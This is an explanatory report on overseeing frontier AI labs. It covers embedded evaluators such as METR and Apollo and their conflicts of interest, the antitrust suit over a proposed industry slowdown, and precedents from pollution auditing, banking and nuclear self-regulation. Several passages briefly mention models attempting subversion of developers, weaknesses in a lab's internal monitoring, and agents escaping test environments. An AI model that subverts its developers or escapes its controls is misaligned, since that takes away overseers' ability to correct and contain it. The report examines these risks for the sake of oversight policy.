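Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that hard testing does not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If a claim such as the third turned out to be false, Apollo would have a definite finding to report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks earlier, proposed building embedded evaluations around a developer's safety claims in this way. It also warned that such evaluations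 may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The interview rule protects OpenAI from rumor, but it also prevents a worried employee from getting a concern published just by describing it to Apollo.

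Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and are not assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed; METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents. The missing compliance check is the most important gap for pacing, because nobody under these agreements is responsible for noticing if OpenAI breaks a promise to pause.

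### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Reuters had reported earlier in October that the two companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had proposed minimum standards in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that labs should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. They also asked for several evaluators at each lab, direct access to company boards, and funding that would continue after an unfavorable report.

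METR relies on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cannot take donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. It does accept significant free model use from the companies it studies. AVERI similarly refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but takes free credits from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Free use is a smaller conflict of interest than cash, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with it. But METR does much of its research on these companies' models, so a lab could hurt it by withdrawing credits and access.

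**The Moskovitz shares.** In September, Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR is indirectly funded by Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In a post that drew nearly 5 million views, he argued that the shares help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Forbes had estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation.

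Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organization. Neither reply rules out that money from the same fortune reaches METR. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but METR says the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds without naming their donors. METR's rules bar gifts from AI companies and their employees, but not from a foundation that holds shares in an AI company.

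So Bass may be right about the chain of money, and METR may also be right that it takes nothing from labs. It is unclear how much the chain matters. A foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic has a reason to prefer good news about it, while a donor who worries about AI catastrophe may be more inclined to pay for bad news. Bass alleges that the money buys both frightening media coverage and suspiciously positive reviews. METR doesn't look like a bought reviewer, since in March it published several new vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring. Requiring evaluators to disclose large donors' holdings in the labs would take little effort and would let readers judge for themselves.

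The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article that relies on the New York Post, reports that Paul Christiano, who led ARC, was once Dario Amodei's housemate and colleague. It adds that Amodei's sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. METR spun out of ARC in 2023, according to METR's publication list. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic.

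These links show that METR and Anthropic draw on the same small professional community, but they are not evidence that anyone has distorted a finding. Such overlap is hard to avoid because few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a lab. METR also prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies modeled on it put into practice. An evaluator may be slow to notice flaws in an approach it helped to invent, even if it has no financial stake. METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

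**Accenture.** Anthropic also lists the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, Accenture could accept a fee as long as it did not depend on the result. The condition about other significant business is harder to meet, because in December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to corporate clients, with training for about 30,000 Accenture employees. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to meet that standard, but it would still be evaluating a product that it earns money from installing.

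Accenture's role is at an early stage, and the firm has less access and fewer publishing rights than METR. Its work currently resembles ordinary consulting more than public oversight.

### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories pick their auditors

The best evidence on who should pay evaluators comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each large polluting plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

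The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians re-measured a random sample of the readings shortly after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks more closely also earned more.

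Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit. Even if every reported violation was genuine, a plant over the limit had only about a 12% chance (7 divided by 59) of being reported. In the two-lab example, where the fine is 5 and the gain from cheating is 2, a 12% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 0.6.

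Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator because it could impose costly penalties, including closure.

Not all of this carries over to AI. The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and re-checked all at once, so its main result can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the other changes. Measuring dust in a chimney is also much easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developers, and a second evaluator could honestly disagree with the first. Most importantly, the Gujarat plants cleaned up because a regulator could act on the auditors' reports, whereas an honest report about an AI lab currently goes to readers who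 can't fine the lab.

### Bank examiners who became too friendly

Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic made the same comparison in October while admitting that it is imperfect. Regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners in the biggest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but they failed to stop the banks from taking the risks that caused it.

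In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed problems at the banks. Beim and Christopher McCurdy interviewed staff, and their *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* concluded that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so had looked less aggressively for problems and followed up less forcefully on those they found. One interviewee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Staff were also reluctant to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus tended to water down their findings.

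The banks did not choose these examiners or pay their salaries, so the reforms that worked in Gujarat would not have solved the problem. Part of the problem was that examiners needed information from the banks' staff, and some supervisors believed that a non-confrontational style would help them get it. Embedded evaluators in AI labs will feel the same pressure, perhaps more strongly, because a bank has a legal duty to answer its examiner, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague, which is generous but also leads people to start feeling like colleagues.

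METR has one advantage over the New York Fed's examiners in that it publishes its findings, so other researchers can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. The examiners' findings about individual banks were confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell if an examiner was becoming too lenient.

### Designing an evaluator that will report bad news

The Gujarat results suggest that someone other than the lab should choose its evaluator. Purely random assignment would be awkward because only a handful of organizations can do the work, and a biosecurity specialist can't usefully check training logs. Instead, a government or an independent body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign at least one to every lab, and the lab could still invite others. The same body could send another evaluator to repeat a sample of the checks.

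Evaluators could be funded from a pool to which all labs contribute in proportion to, say, their spending on computing power. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to finance audits at scale. A pool works only if the labs can't cut their contributions after a bad report and don't control the board that hands out the money. Donations avoid relying on the labs for money, but they may not be large enough for the whole industry. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it is one of the best-known organizations in the field.

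Rotating evaluators is the usual remedy for the deference that Beim found. OpenAI's engagements of six weeks to four months leave evaluators little time to become too friendly with staff, but also little time to learn where to look. Keeping the same organization while regularly replacing its individual evaluators would preserve more of the knowledge. Evaluators would still need to be barred from working at the lab for some time afterwards, since an evaluator hoping to be hired has a reason to be agreeable.

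METR's publication terms at Anthropic are the best so far, and regulators could make them a minimum. The right to object publicly to a redaction matters because it lets an evaluator reveal excessive secrecy without revealing the secret. But publication is a poor way to handle an emergency. An evaluator that finds agents are escaping from a test environment should have a duty to tell a government body immediately and in confidence, because a right to publish still leaves it free to stay quiet to keep its relationship with the lab. Such a duty would probably require legislation, and Amodei included embedded evaluators among the principles for a federal law that he proposed in November.

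Finally, evaluators and the employees who talk to them need protection. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, an evaluator who depends on interviews learns less when staff are afraid. A lab could agree in advance on what staff may tell an evaluator, and let someone outside the company hear disputes before it dismisses anyone for such a conversation. If a lab wants to end an evaluator's work early, it should have to give its reasons publicly, and the evaluator should keep the right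 to publish what it has already found.

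## The proposed slowdown agreement among rival labs and the lawsuit against it

An embedded evaluator can confirm that a lab has slowed down, but a rival that keeps racing can still take that lab's customers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, addresses this in the second step of its plan, an agreement among labs in democratic countries on safety standards and speed limits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI) endorsed variations on the plan within hours. Six days after the essay came out, four customers sued all four companies, including Amodei's Anthropic.

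### What Amodei asked for

The law firm Holland & Knight describes two forms the limits could take. Under a checkpoint, a model that reached a certain capability, such as a set success rate at breaking into computer systems, would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer could train it further or deploy it. A cap would limit the ingredients of a frontier model, such as the computing power for training or the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint affects only labs whose models reach it, whereas a cap slows every lab, even one whose models are harmless. Caps are easier to verify, because outsiders can measure computing power more reliably than danger, but they look more like a cartel's quotas.

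Amodei expected legal trouble, and a footnote to his essay mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers, which are government exemptions from competition law for a stated kind of cooperation. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as saying the government need not join the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This is a modest request, since such a waiver would let labs talk about safety but not slow down together. The industry's request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on October 7 that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

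Amodei prefers regulation to such a pact. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulating all American frontier labs the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers those that won't cooperate.

The other chief executives were fairly vague in their support. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has proposed an industry standards body, also voiced support. In the statements the press reported, none named a speed, a date or a model to hold back.

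Governments were less welcoming. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump's refusal was awkward for Amodei, whose plan relied on Washington to mediate the talks or at least permit them.

### Buist v. Anthropic

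The customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers and seek an injunction and treble damages, which are three times their proven losses.

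They sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that the other executives accepted it in their replies. In their complaint, they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

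The timing of those statements is central to the case. Amodei wrote that the labs would need a waiver for certain conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs take the request for a waiver as proof that the labs understood the legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

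The alleged harm is that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. The plaintiffs do not claim that the labs invented the danger, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told CBS News that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety. He and Amodei disagree far more about who should be allowed to respond to the danger than about whether it exists.

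**Proving an agreement.** A lab that decides alone to slow down does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the complaint showed only parallel behavior, which each company could have chosen for its own reasons. Plaintiffs need evidence of a shared commitment, but it need not be written or secret.

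The executives share the opinion in their posts that the industry should slow down. It is harder to find a commitment there, since the posts don't make clear what a lab would have to do to break the deal. Altman's promise on evaluators is definite, but letting an outsider inspect a lab does not hold back any product. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, they can demand records of what the three companies discussed during those weeks.

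A company can face antitrust action over a proposal it makes in public. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, reached a settlement with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. One of its executives had used a call with stock analysts to outline terms for ending a price war with its only real competitor. The competitor had not accepted, so the FTC relied on its own statute, which lets it pursue a mere invitation to collude. Private plaintiffs can't sue under that statute, so the customers in *Buist* have to prove that somebody accepted.

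Competitors may jointly ask the government for favorable treatment without violating the Sherman Act, even when they hope to hurt a rival. This rule comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, *Noerr* and *Pennington*. Amodei's waiver request therefore can't itself violate the Act. Courts sometimes admit such requests as evidence of purpose, but this one is fairly weak evidence, because companies that want to obey the law also ask what it allows.

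The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, so they had little time to lose anything. To collect damages, they would have to identify the better product they would have had without the alleged pact. OpenAI stopped training later in September and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it attributed those decisions to a security failure and poor test results. Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's "security and alignment", as Amodei put it in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Each company would have had reason to make these choices without a pact. The plaintiffs could answer that delaying a model is easier for a lab when it expects its rivals to do the same.

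SpaceXAI has tried to separate itself from the joint case and to invoke arbitration, which would send claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs urged the judge on October 27 to refuse. On November 16, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's bid to separate itself. That ruling did not settle whether the four companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be legal.

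### How a court would judge a real pact

If the labs signed a contract to delay their next models by six months, nobody would doubt that an agreement existed, and the case would depend on what kind of agreement it was.

Almost every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so defendants can't argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Price-fixing and limits on output are the standard examples, at least when they are "naked", meaning that the firms do nothing together except restrict competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that rivals who agree to pause are promising one another not to build or release anything new. A court could therefore classify the pause as a naked limit on output.

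Good motives do not keep an agreement among competitors from being illegal per se. In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this boycott was illegal per se, even though higher pay might well have improved their clients' representation.

A restraint is easier to defend if it is ancillary, meaning it is a minor part of a legitimate joint project and the project reasonably needs it. Two labs that build a shared facility for testing models could agree not to train their own systems on what they learn about each other's models, since neither would otherwise submit its models for testing. They could probably also agree to wait for the facility's results before release. A promise to hold back all new models for a year would not be ancillary, because the facility can run without it.

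When a restraint is neither naked nor clearly ancillary, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. For a six-month delay, the plaintiff might propose delaying only models that fail a test, and the labs would need to explain why that would not be enough.

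Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason even to a limit on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to a cap on televised college football games, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. The Court still struck the cap down. The labs could argue that safe AI also requires cooperation, but even without a pact, each of them already sells models that it calls safe.

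### The engineers and the carmakers

The labs would have the most trouble with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The justices didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because Congress had made competition the national policy and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was bad for its customers.

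The case for a pacing pact also depends on the claim that competition makes companies careless, but some differences might help the labs. Felstead suggests that a court might be kinder to a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. The engineers' ban was also very broad, covering simple projects as well as complicated ones, while a checkpoint that stops only dangerous models would be much narrower. Still, a lab that joined would risk treble damages by relying on a distinction that no court has accepted.

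The Court did leave room for professional rules that promote competition, and a safety pact could qualify if it helps buyers. Customers can't easily tell which of two models is more likely to deceive them. If the labs agreed to run the same tests and publish the results, customers could compare models on safety and the labs would have to compete on it. This argument works poorly for a slowdown, which leaves buyers with fewer products to compare.

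The European Commission decided a closer case in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) had met regularly to discuss how to clean diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, that breaks down nitrogen oxides. More fluid removes more pollution but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so.

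The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. The Commission had never before punished a cartel only for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines. A pact to hold back technology can therefore be illegal in Europe even if the companies never discuss prices. Avoiding a signed contract would not protect the labs either. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), in a discussion of pricing software, cites a senior Commission official who said that concerted practices or exchanges of information are enough for a violation, even without a formal agreement.

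The labs could fairly object that the carmakers agreed to do less for public health, whereas the labs would be agreeing to do more for public safety. But a pact's effect depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum. If the labs promise at least two weeks of testing before each release, any of them can test for longer and advertise it, but if they promise exactly two weeks so that none has to match a more careful rival, they repeat the carmakers' agreement. The Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including common standards for the tank's filler neck and the quality of the fluid.

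EU law also offers a defense that American law lacks. An agreement that restricts competition can be legal if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. But a lab would need evidence of these benefits, which is difficult to provide when the benefit is preventing a disaster.

### From sharing incidents to slowing down together

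The legal risk rises as labs go from sharing information about dangers to making joint decisions about products. No court has ruled on any of these arrangements for AI, so the order in the table is an estimate.

| Cooperation, from safest to riskiest | Example | Main legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing incidents | A lab tells rivals how its agents escaped a test environment | The reports also reveal release dates or other business plans |
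| Joint testing | Labs fund a shared facility that tests all their models | The facility shuts out competitors or leaks their secrets |
| Common thresholds | Labs agree which test result requires added safeguards | Members choose a threshold that suits their own models, or treat it as a ceiling |
| Compute limits | Labs cap the computing power for a training run | The cap restricts an ingredient of every member's products |
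| A joint slowdown | Labs delay their next models by six months | The delay restricts output directly, whether or not the models are dangerous |

Incident sharing has a good precedent in a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC, which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques, but not to release timing or the pace of development. A lab can report that an agent escaped through a misconfigured server without disclosing that the model was due for release in March.

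Even cooperation on security can shut out competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a consortium that uses the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Its members get exclusive access to a version of the model that Anthropic describes as far more capable than anything public. An April article in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could violate section 1, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Since the advantage would come from membership, open and published criteria for joining would weaken the objection.

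Common thresholds have a worse history, because competitors can abuse a safety standard. In 1980 an American fire-safety association considered whether its electrical code should approve plastic pipes for wiring. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube* (1988) that a plastic-pipe maker could recover damages. An AI threshold would be easier to manipulate than this vote, since a handful of labs would write it and few outsiders could tell whether it was meant to address a danger or exploit a competitor's weakness.

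Compute limits and joint slowdowns come closest to being per se illegal, though their design matters. Felstead assesses the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, and sees little legal risk when each lab decides for itself under public pressure but much more when the labs sign an agreement to pause. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still keeps another lab's product off the market.

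He also points out that commitment, verification and penalties make a pact effective but are each evidence of an illegal agreement. In the two-lab example, the pact held only if the expected penalty for racing was above 2. If the pact is illegal, a court will generally refuse to enforce the fine, so the expected penalty falls to whatever reputational damage a defector suffers. The labs would then face the legal risk of a cartel without a reliable way to stop each other from racing.

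### Do the labs need a waiver?

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that AI companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote that "there’s no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Stanley Woodward, who now leads the Antitrust Division, also suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety collaboration, and he offered to meet with any frontier lab that has a concrete concern. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, identifies several existing legal routes for collective safety work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

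Lehane also saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He and Kanter disagree with Amodei less than it seems, because "coordination" can mean either safety talks or a joint slowdown. They are probably right that labs can discuss vulnerabilities and test methods without a waiver. Their argument does not make a joint slowdown legal, and Kanter's preference for independent decisions implies that he would not want it to be. Labs that want to slow down together do need a change in the law, so the public question is whether Congress should allow the slowdown. A general debate about "safety conversations" tends to hide that question.

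Others see the request itself as evidence of a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, telling the labs to stop claiming that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse, although they also aim to structure safety talks in the meantime. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the plan as a sort of cartel among the largest American companies and complains that Amodei never explains how he reached his forecast of disaster within six to twelve months. This last criticism is useful even to people who trust his motives, because an exemption justified by a catastrophe months away should depend on evidence that people outside the labs can examine.

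The companies also have financial ties with one another. AI Central notes that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has profited greatly from its stake in Anthropic. Google, a defendant in *Buist*, invests in Anthropic as well. A company that owns part of its competitor loses less when the competitor wins, so it has less reason to race and may favor a slowdown more than its customers do.

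FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington that a request by labs for both regulation and an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect established firms from newcomers. He was giving a personal opinion and said the president would set AI policy. The charge that pacing favors the leading labs applies to regulation as well as to pacts, and an exemption would strengthen that charge only if the leading labs controlled who could join the pact.

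On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether competitors need special protection if they slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety.

### What each legal route protects

No federal agency can simply issue the waiver that Amodei described. An agency can promise not to sue, and it can publish its reading of the law, but Mondaq points out that it can't create a new exemption from a statute. The customers in *Buist* could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved every meeting. Labs that want to cooperate have these options:

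| Route | What it protects | What remains exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each lab decides alone | Any lab, because section 1 requires an agreement | A lab that slows down while its rivals race |
| Justice Department review letter | A described plan, from a suit by the department | The same plan, from suits by customers and states |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, from per se treatment and treble damages | Limits on the partners' other research and products |
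| Statutory safe harbor | Any cooperation that Congress specifies | Customers, if Congress writes it too broadly |

To get a review letter, companies describe a planned arrangement, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department publishes the request and its answer, which gives outsiders a chance to object. The process can be quick. Early in the Covid pandemic in 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within a week. But the department can change its mind, and state attorneys general don't have to follow its view. A letter would suit joint testing or an incident exchange better than a slowdown, which private plaintiffs would probably challenge in court immediately.

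General guidance could help with ordinary cooperation. In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the Justice Department and FTC guidelines that described when collaborations among competitors were legally safe. The two agencies opened an inquiry on replacement guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by July. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, suggested a market-share threshold of 25% for research collaborations. A threshold like that would do little for a pacing pact, which is worthwhile only if the market leaders join.

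Unlike guidance, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act binds courts. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to encourage joint research. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing owe only actual damages rather than triple damages. If a court found that 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, the labs would owe $60 million under the act and $180 million without it. Antitrust plaintiffs can collect the full amount from any one defendant, so the difference would matter even to the smallest lab in the group.

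The act was written for companies that want to build something together. With a limited exception for protecting trade secrets, it does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research or their sales of products from outside the venture. A pacing pact restricts both. The labs could use the act to run a joint testing facility or to study alignment, but it would not cover an added promise to stop training.

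Congress could write a safe harbor for specified kinds of safety cooperation, which could protect labs from federal, state and private suits if its text covers all three. Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that keep it from protecting ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop when a model crosses a capability threshold, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. By the end of November Amodei had also turned to legislation, proposing five principles that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

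### Rules for any talks

The labs may keep talking before Congress acts. Amodei emphasized government presence as the safeguard, but that presence alone does not make an agreement legal. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and some federal officials knew about the program. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that tacit official approval gave the companies no immunity.

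The Defense Production Act contains a stronger model. It lets companies make voluntary agreements at the government's invitation and gives them a defense against antitrust suits, including suits under state law. In return, the government announces in advance the meetings at which companies develop an agreement, antitrust officials attend them, and the public can inspect a verbatim transcript, except for protected parts. An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The defense fails if a company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

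This part of the act would be an awkward basis for a slowdown, because Congress meant it mainly to help the country produce what it needs for its defense. An administration would have to argue that national security requires producing less of something. Trump's rejection of the slowdown also makes an invitation unlikely. Congress could still copy the conditions into a new law, with some changes. Five years is far too long for a pact about models that may be obsolete in one, so a sensible law might end the pact after six months unless an independent body finds that the danger remains. Before transcripts were published, an official outside the labs would need to remove anything that helps an attacker.

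Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check whether the arrangement excludes anyone. An independent body could reduce what the labs share with each other by collecting each lab's training plans and telling the labs only whether all of them are within the agreed limit. No lab would then learn when a competitor's next model was coming, but each would still learn that no competitor was about to surprise it.

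Smaller developers should also have a say. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". Giving Cohere a seat would not fully address his objection, because smaller labs are competitors too and might accept a pact that slowed the leaders more than themselves. Customers and independent researchers, who have no product to protect, could read the transcripts and challenge a renewal.

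## How nuclear operators and chemical makers regulated themselves

Two other American industries have tried to hold their members to common safety rules without a new law. Companies that run nuclear power plants set up an organization in 1979 to inspect one another, and chemical makers adopted a safety code in 1989. The nuclear arrangement seems to have made plants safer. The chemical code probably reduced accidents, but plants whose owners adopted it polluted more than similar plants whose owners had not.

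### Inspections, grades and insurance

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and said the industry should also set and police its own. Two months later, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose president answers to a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. The utilities acted because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, called this "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

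The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO to find out whether offshore drillers should copy it. Its 2011 report, in the chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, describes how INPO worked at the time. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant and another week or two writing up the inspection. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking.

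INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

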